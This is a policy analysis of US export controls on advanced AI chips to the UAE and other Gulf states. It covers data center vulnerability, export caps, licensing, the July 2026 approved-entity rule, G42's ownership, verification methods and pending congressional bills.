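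Putting a data center underground protects its servers better than its cooling and power equipment. Almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt site has to release about a gigawatt of heat into the air or water outside. Its cooling equipment therefore stays at least partly exposed, as do its transformers and power lines. Brookings notes that damage to any of these can take a large cluster offline. The owner could replace them much sooner than the chips, though, so an attack on a cluster in a bunker could interrupt it for some months instead of destroying it.

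The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is about 100 kilometers from Iranian territory, less than half Abu Dhabi's distance. Hundreds of meters of rock would more than make up for the shorter distance, but the rock would not protect the power lines to the mountain.

Interceptor missiles cost far more than the drones they shoot down. Common estimates put the price of an Iranian attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000, about the same as one advanced GPU. A single Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a rack of 72 GPUs, which costs almost $3 million. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, but Brookings doubts that any of these measures will reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones.

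Splitting the campus among several sites would limit what a single strike could destroy. If the UAE divided 5 GW evenly among ten sites, a strike on one would destroy at most 500 MW. This arrangement would work better for answering users' questions than for training models, which the slow connections between sites would hamper. The UAE would also need more guards, technicians and power lines, and if a developer ran its model at all ten sites, someone could steal it from any of them.

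## Conditions that are meant to make the exports safe

The United States relies on the conditions it attaches to chip exports to prevent leaks and misuse. Bunkers and interceptors may protect chips in the Gulf from missiles, but they do not address these risks. Since January 2025, the United States has written three kinds of rules: limits on how much computing power a country may have, a separate license for each sale, and a list of recipients that may buy without a license. All three require checks on whether buyers have kept their promises.

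### The diffusion rule's caps

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy top chips with few restrictions. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, faced national caps on how many they could buy.

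The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance per country for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS planned to approve most license applications until a country reached its cap and to refuse them after that. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one recipient needed no license and did not count toward the cap.

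Large data center companies could apply for approvals outside the national cap, with other limits:

- A company headquartered in the United States or a close partner could build in most of the world without a license for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
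- A company from another country, such as G42, could apply for one country at a time. It could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2027.

The 7 percent limit would have changed the plans for Abu Dhabi. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have put at most 350,000 of them in the UAE. The first gigawatt of the campus would hold about 800,000. To install all of those itself, a company would have needed more than 11 million worldwide.

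The best argument for caps is that they limit the possible harm even when the exporter has misjudged the buyer, so officials deciding whether to export do not have to estimate the probabilities as precisely. If a country has 50,000 H100s, no more than 50,000 can be lost to a leak, a seizure or a missile strike. The 7 percent limit also protects companies from hold-ups, since a company with so little of its capacity in one country can refuse an unreasonable demand.

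Caps are crude, however. This one gave Switzerland and Kazakhstan the same allowance, although few people in Washington worry about them equally. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it complained that the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. A fixed cap also becomes a smaller share of the world's AI computing power as the industry grows. Fifty thousand H100s made up 0.25 percent at the end of 2025 and about 0.1 percent a year later. The exemption for small orders also left a gap, because thirty shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have obtained 51,000, more than the national cap.

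On May 13, 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the caps, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That same day, Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described a plan to let the UAE buy more than 20 times as many chips as the cap allowed. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee on China, responded that such deals needed "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails".

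Quantity limits have since returned in individual agreements. Washington will authorize 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, which is in effect a cap, though Qatar negotiated it and it is six times the earlier limit by number of chips.

### A license for each sale

Without the diffusion rule, chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses under the 2023 controls. To get one, an exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. BIS normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

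Officials used this freedom to treat American and Emirati buyers differently. In October 2025 they approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 argued that its "gold-standard" security made it a safe owner of the chips too. A month later, G42 and Humain received their allowances of 35,000 chips each.

The Commerce Department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. One condition has become visible through The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which reports that in February 2026 G42 built monitoring into its data centers to American specifications. How useful the monitoring is depends on whether it records who uses the chips or only confirms that they are there.

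Keeping the requirements secret may prevent smugglers from learning how to evade the checks. It also prevents Congress and the public from judging whether the requirements are as strict as the department says, or whether Humain must meet the same ones as G42.

The main advantage of licenses is that officials can see what happens to one shipment before they approve the next. Suppose they divide 35,000 chips into seven licenses for 5,000 each, and 500 chips from the first shipment go missing. They can hold back the other 30,000 until the buyer explains the loss. A buyer that wants more chips therefore has a reason to follow the license terms after every delivery.

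The main drawback is delay. G42 waited six months from the May 2025 agreement for its first large authorization, and it could not know beforehand how many chips it would get. A company planning a gigawatt of data centers has to order transformers and sign up customers long before the last chips arrive. It may refuse to build if each stage depends on another decision by the U.S. government.

### The July 2026 rule

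The rule that BIS issued in July 2026 replaced many of these decisions with a list of approved entities. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. Exporters can normally ship top AI chips to countries in this group without a license and use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for many military and dual-use goods. For the UAE, BIS restricted both advantages to the approved entities.

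| Recipient in the UAE | Top AI chips without a license | Other goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Everyone else | No | No |

The last row includes Emirati state-owned corporations and government contractors. It also includes American companies outside the eight and MGX, although BIS promised to review MGX's applications favorably. A shipment qualifies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user have approval. Even then, BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous users and uses, such as nuclear weapons work, still apply.

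Other companies can ask to join the list. Under the Federal Register text, the secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no stated part in this process. Their absence is odd, since the Defense Department knows the most about Emirati military cooperation with China and the Energy Department has experts on supercomputers and nuclear weapons.

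Compared with individual licenses, the list lets American cloud companies plan several years ahead and lets BIS spend more time on unknown resellers, which have been a larger source of smuggling than well-known companies. But it will not save BIS much time on the UAE itself, since BIS expected the new license exceptions to remove only about 50 applications a year. The buyers benefit most, because they no longer have to wait for licenses.

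The rule's text requires no inspections, location checks or customer reports from approved chip recipients. Any such duties come from the May 2025 agreement or separate promises, which the two governments have not published in full. Just Security argued in August 2026 that it was unclear what the United States had received in return for loosening the controls.

A breach shows how the three designs differ. Suppose investigators discover that a Gulf company has let 2,000 chips go to China.

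| Design | What limits the company's purchases before the discovery | Washington's easiest response |
|---|---|---|
| Caps | The national cap, or the company's own limit | Refuse further chips for the company |
| Individual licenses | The quantity licensed so far | Delay the next license |
| Named recipients | Its money and Nvidia's supply | Take the company off the list |

### G42's deadline

BIS gave G42 and Core42 approval for only about nine months. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply through the 30-day process to stay on the list. Even if they do, their approval ends on that date under the text of the rule unless BIS gives notice that it will continue.

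BIS did not define "U.S. company" in the rule, and G42 has been looking at ways to become one. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*, citing the same report, adds that G42 was considering a new entity in the United States.

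The two options could have very different effects. American companies that bought a majority of the voting shares could appoint most of the directors, replace the chief executive and open the records to auditors. A new entity in Delaware might keep the same Emirati owners and managers. American courts could reach its property in the United States more easily, but largely the same people would make decisions in Abu Dhabi.

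Even a majority sale needs a careful definition. Suppose an American company buys 51 percent of G42, and an Emirati fund owns 15 percent of that American company. Emirati investors would still hold about 57 percent of the economic interest in G42, 49 percent directly and nearly 8 percent through the buyer. But American managers might control G42, so BIS would have to decide whether who controls the company matters more than who receives its profits.

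American ownership would make it harder for G42 to cooperate secretly with China, because more people with duties under American law would see the company's records. But the new American owners would also have a reason to oppose cutting off G42's chips later.

### Inspections and customer screening

Inspectors can detect large-scale diversion of chips by checking a random sample of racks, but only if the host lets them in soon after they ask. A company with two weeks' notice may be able to borrow servers from another site and return them afterward.

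BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. The officer has no power to search buildings there, so the arrangement is less useful if the government protects smugglers than if it wants to catch them.

The exporter can penalize companies whose governments block inspections. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that if a foreign government prevented an inspection for 60 days, BIS could put the company on a public list of unverified recipients. After another 60 days, the company could face license requirements for nearly all American goods. China soon allowed a number of inspections it had been delaying, and in December BIS took more than 20 Chinese companies off the unverified list.

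The threat would work well against a small Dubai reseller. BIS seems less likely to use it against the Emirati defense ministry, which can now receive chips without a license and has good military reasons to keep foreigners out of its computer rooms.

Customer screening is meant to control remote access to the chips. Before a cloud company rents out a cluster, it asks who owns the customer, who will use the chips and where the payment comes from. It can also watch for warning signs, such as a new company in Singapore that rents 5,000 GPUs and connects to them only from Shanghai. The November 2026 rule depends on this screening.

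Screening customers depends more on the host government than inspection does. The cloud company has to rely on official ownership records, and the host's courts and police have to treat falsifying them as a crime. An outside auditor can compare customer files with records of electricity use and network traffic, but may hesitate to report embarrassing findings if the host government can expel them.

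### American operators

Many proposals address several harms at once by putting an American company in charge of the chips. The company controls repairs and disposal, so servers are harder to steal. It knows its customers and can refuse, for example, an Emirati security service that wants to process intercepted phone calls. Its employees must also obey American export law.

The arrangement depends on the host government not interfering with the operator. Emirati police could enter a Microsoft data center as easily as one owned by G42, though Microsoft would probably notice and could tell Washington. The host also controls visas for foreign staff. An operator that hires mostly local technicians offers less protection against spying than its nationality suggests.

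An American company that uses exported chips does not always operate the data center that houses them. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* describes Stargate UAE as a G42 facility. OpenAI can control the software it runs there but may have much less say over who repairs the servers or has access to the building.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would let the exporter check for diversion without sending anyone to the site. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes it as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. The most technical version relies on the speed of light:

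1. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the answer.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a chip's answer 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal covered at most 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, about 6,500 kilometers away, could not answer in less than 65 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

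The result shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle on a map. Southern Iran is also within 400 kilometers of Abu Dhabi, so it would rule out China but not Iran. Ordinary network delays make the circle larger, because signals rarely take the shortest route. Using servers in several places would narrow the area.

The location check fails if smugglers extract the secret key from a chip, because they can then leave a cheap computer in Abu Dhabi to answer while the chip works in Shenzhen. A missing answer is also hard to interpret. If 1 percent of G42's 35,000 chips were switched off for repairs at any time, 350 would fail to answer, and an inspector would still have to find out why.

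Location verification needs the least help from the host of all these checks. An Emirati official could block the signals but could not make a distant chip respond quickly enough to seem nearby. Like counting racks, however, this method provides no information about remote customers.

| Check | Main harm it addresses | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Diversion | Prompt entry to every building |
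| Customer screening | Hidden remote access | Honest company records and no pressure on the cloud company |
| American operator | Remote access, misuse by the host | Respect for the operator's control of the site |
| Location verification | Diversion | Working network connections |
| Security standards for model weights | Theft | No spying by its own intelligence service |

None of these conditions makes a missile strike less likely or addresses uses that Washington has allowed, such as weapons design by the Emirati armed forces.

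Whether chips can verify their location is both a political and a technical question. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports mandatory tracking, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which took his account from MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is consistent with a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had already demonstrated such software in private.

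### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval of the bill on March 26. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, and that Beijing objected.

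On December 8, a senior House Republican released the final text of the defense bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill includes all three measures and that Congress is on track to pass them within days. As of December 9, they were not law. Some caution is warranted because, according to Lawfare, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to countries of concern, and Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support.

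| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on sales to the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Makes exporters verify where chips are | Direct |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks the best chips for China and gives Congress more power over exports | Mostly indirect |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment | Makes China a weaker alternative supplier |

The Chip Security Act matters most for partner states because it would apply to exports to any foreign country. The June version in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose among inspections, signals that verify location, and regular statements from an American operator that it can account for every chip. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies,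 so Microsoft might only have to sign a statement for its chips in Abu Dhabi, while Humain might have to use signals to verify the location of its chips in Riyadh.

The June text would also let the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. It does not direct officials to require physical hardware changes or a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A kill switch could make a seized data center useless, but a Gulf government would have to trust Washington never to use it in an ordinary dispute, and hackers might find it too.

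Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes an earlier version of the bill for requiring "periodic" rather than random inspections and for giving the department too much time. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but both points are sound. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the June deadline, its requirements could arrive as late as December 2027, and G42 could receive a great many chips before then. The department may also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it finds that they hurt national security and the competitiveness of American companies.

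The AI OVERWATCH Act is aimed at China. The version in the defense bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Putting the license requirement in law would give the November 2026 policy a firmer basis, since a later administration can withdraw a regulation much more easily than a law.

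A ban on selling the best chips to China would make leaks from the Gulf more valuable to Chinese buyers. The effect would be larger if the final law also kept a provision from the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April. That provision would cancel existing licenses for China and temporarily refuse new ones even for weaker chips such as the H200. The argument that China can buy good American chips legally anyway would then no longer hold.

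The April version would also have exempted "trusted United States persons" from license requirements outside embargoed countries. To qualify, they would have had to keep ownership and control of the chips, screen customers, accept yearly audits or attest to their compliance, and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company could then have shipped chips to its own data center in Saudi Arabia without a license, while Humain would still have needed one.

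The ownership test would also exclude from this exemption any chips in Abu Dhabi that G42 owned and OpenAI used, though the July rule would still cover them. G42 could not easily become a trusted United States person by selling a majority stake, because most of its planned computing power is in the UAE. The Senate text also defines allied countries by the export lists of January 1, 2026, six months before the UAE joined Group A:5. Any later extension of the program to allies would therefore leave out the UAE unless Congress changed the date.

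### Whether Washington would punish a breach

Checks deter a buyer from breaking its promises only if it expects to be punished when caught. Suppose G42 broke its promises, and removing it from the list would cost American companies 10 units. Removal could not undo the harm already done, so it would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 10 units of later harm. Otherwise Washington would do better to ignore the breach, and G42 could predict that. Delaying one shipment might cost the companies only 1 unit, but officials gave up that option when they exempted G42 from licenses.

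Past cases give mixed evidence. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and shut down its main operations within weeks. President Trump then asked the department to help save the company. In July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, new managers and an American-selected compliance team.

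The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying Russian air defenses, even though Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on moving the work elsewhere. But the air defenses could have exposed the aircraft's secrets, so accepting them would have done more harm than finding new suppliers. The case would be similar if the United States had proof that G42 had given China access to a large cluster.

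Punishment would be harder to carry out if American developers depended on the site. A developer with 7 percent of its computing power in Abu Dhabi could replace it in about four weeks if its total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, but one with 30 percent there would need about four and a half months. The diffusion rule's 7 percent limit would therefore have reduced the possible loss and made the threat of punishment more credible.

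Critics also doubt that officials would want to act on a breach. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee says that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million a year from interest on the reserves behind MGX's stablecoin payment. A family business that earns money from an Emirati customer adds a private reason to the public ones officials already have for avoiding a quarrel with the UAE, though the report does not show that anyone has ignored a breach.

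G42's approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it, which makes the terms easier to enforce. Removing a company from a permanent list would mean announcing a punishment and defending it against the company's American tenants. If BIS has doubts about G42, it can let the approval expire or offer a shorter extension. Once the approval ends, G42 will again need licenses for new chips, though those it has already installed will keep running.
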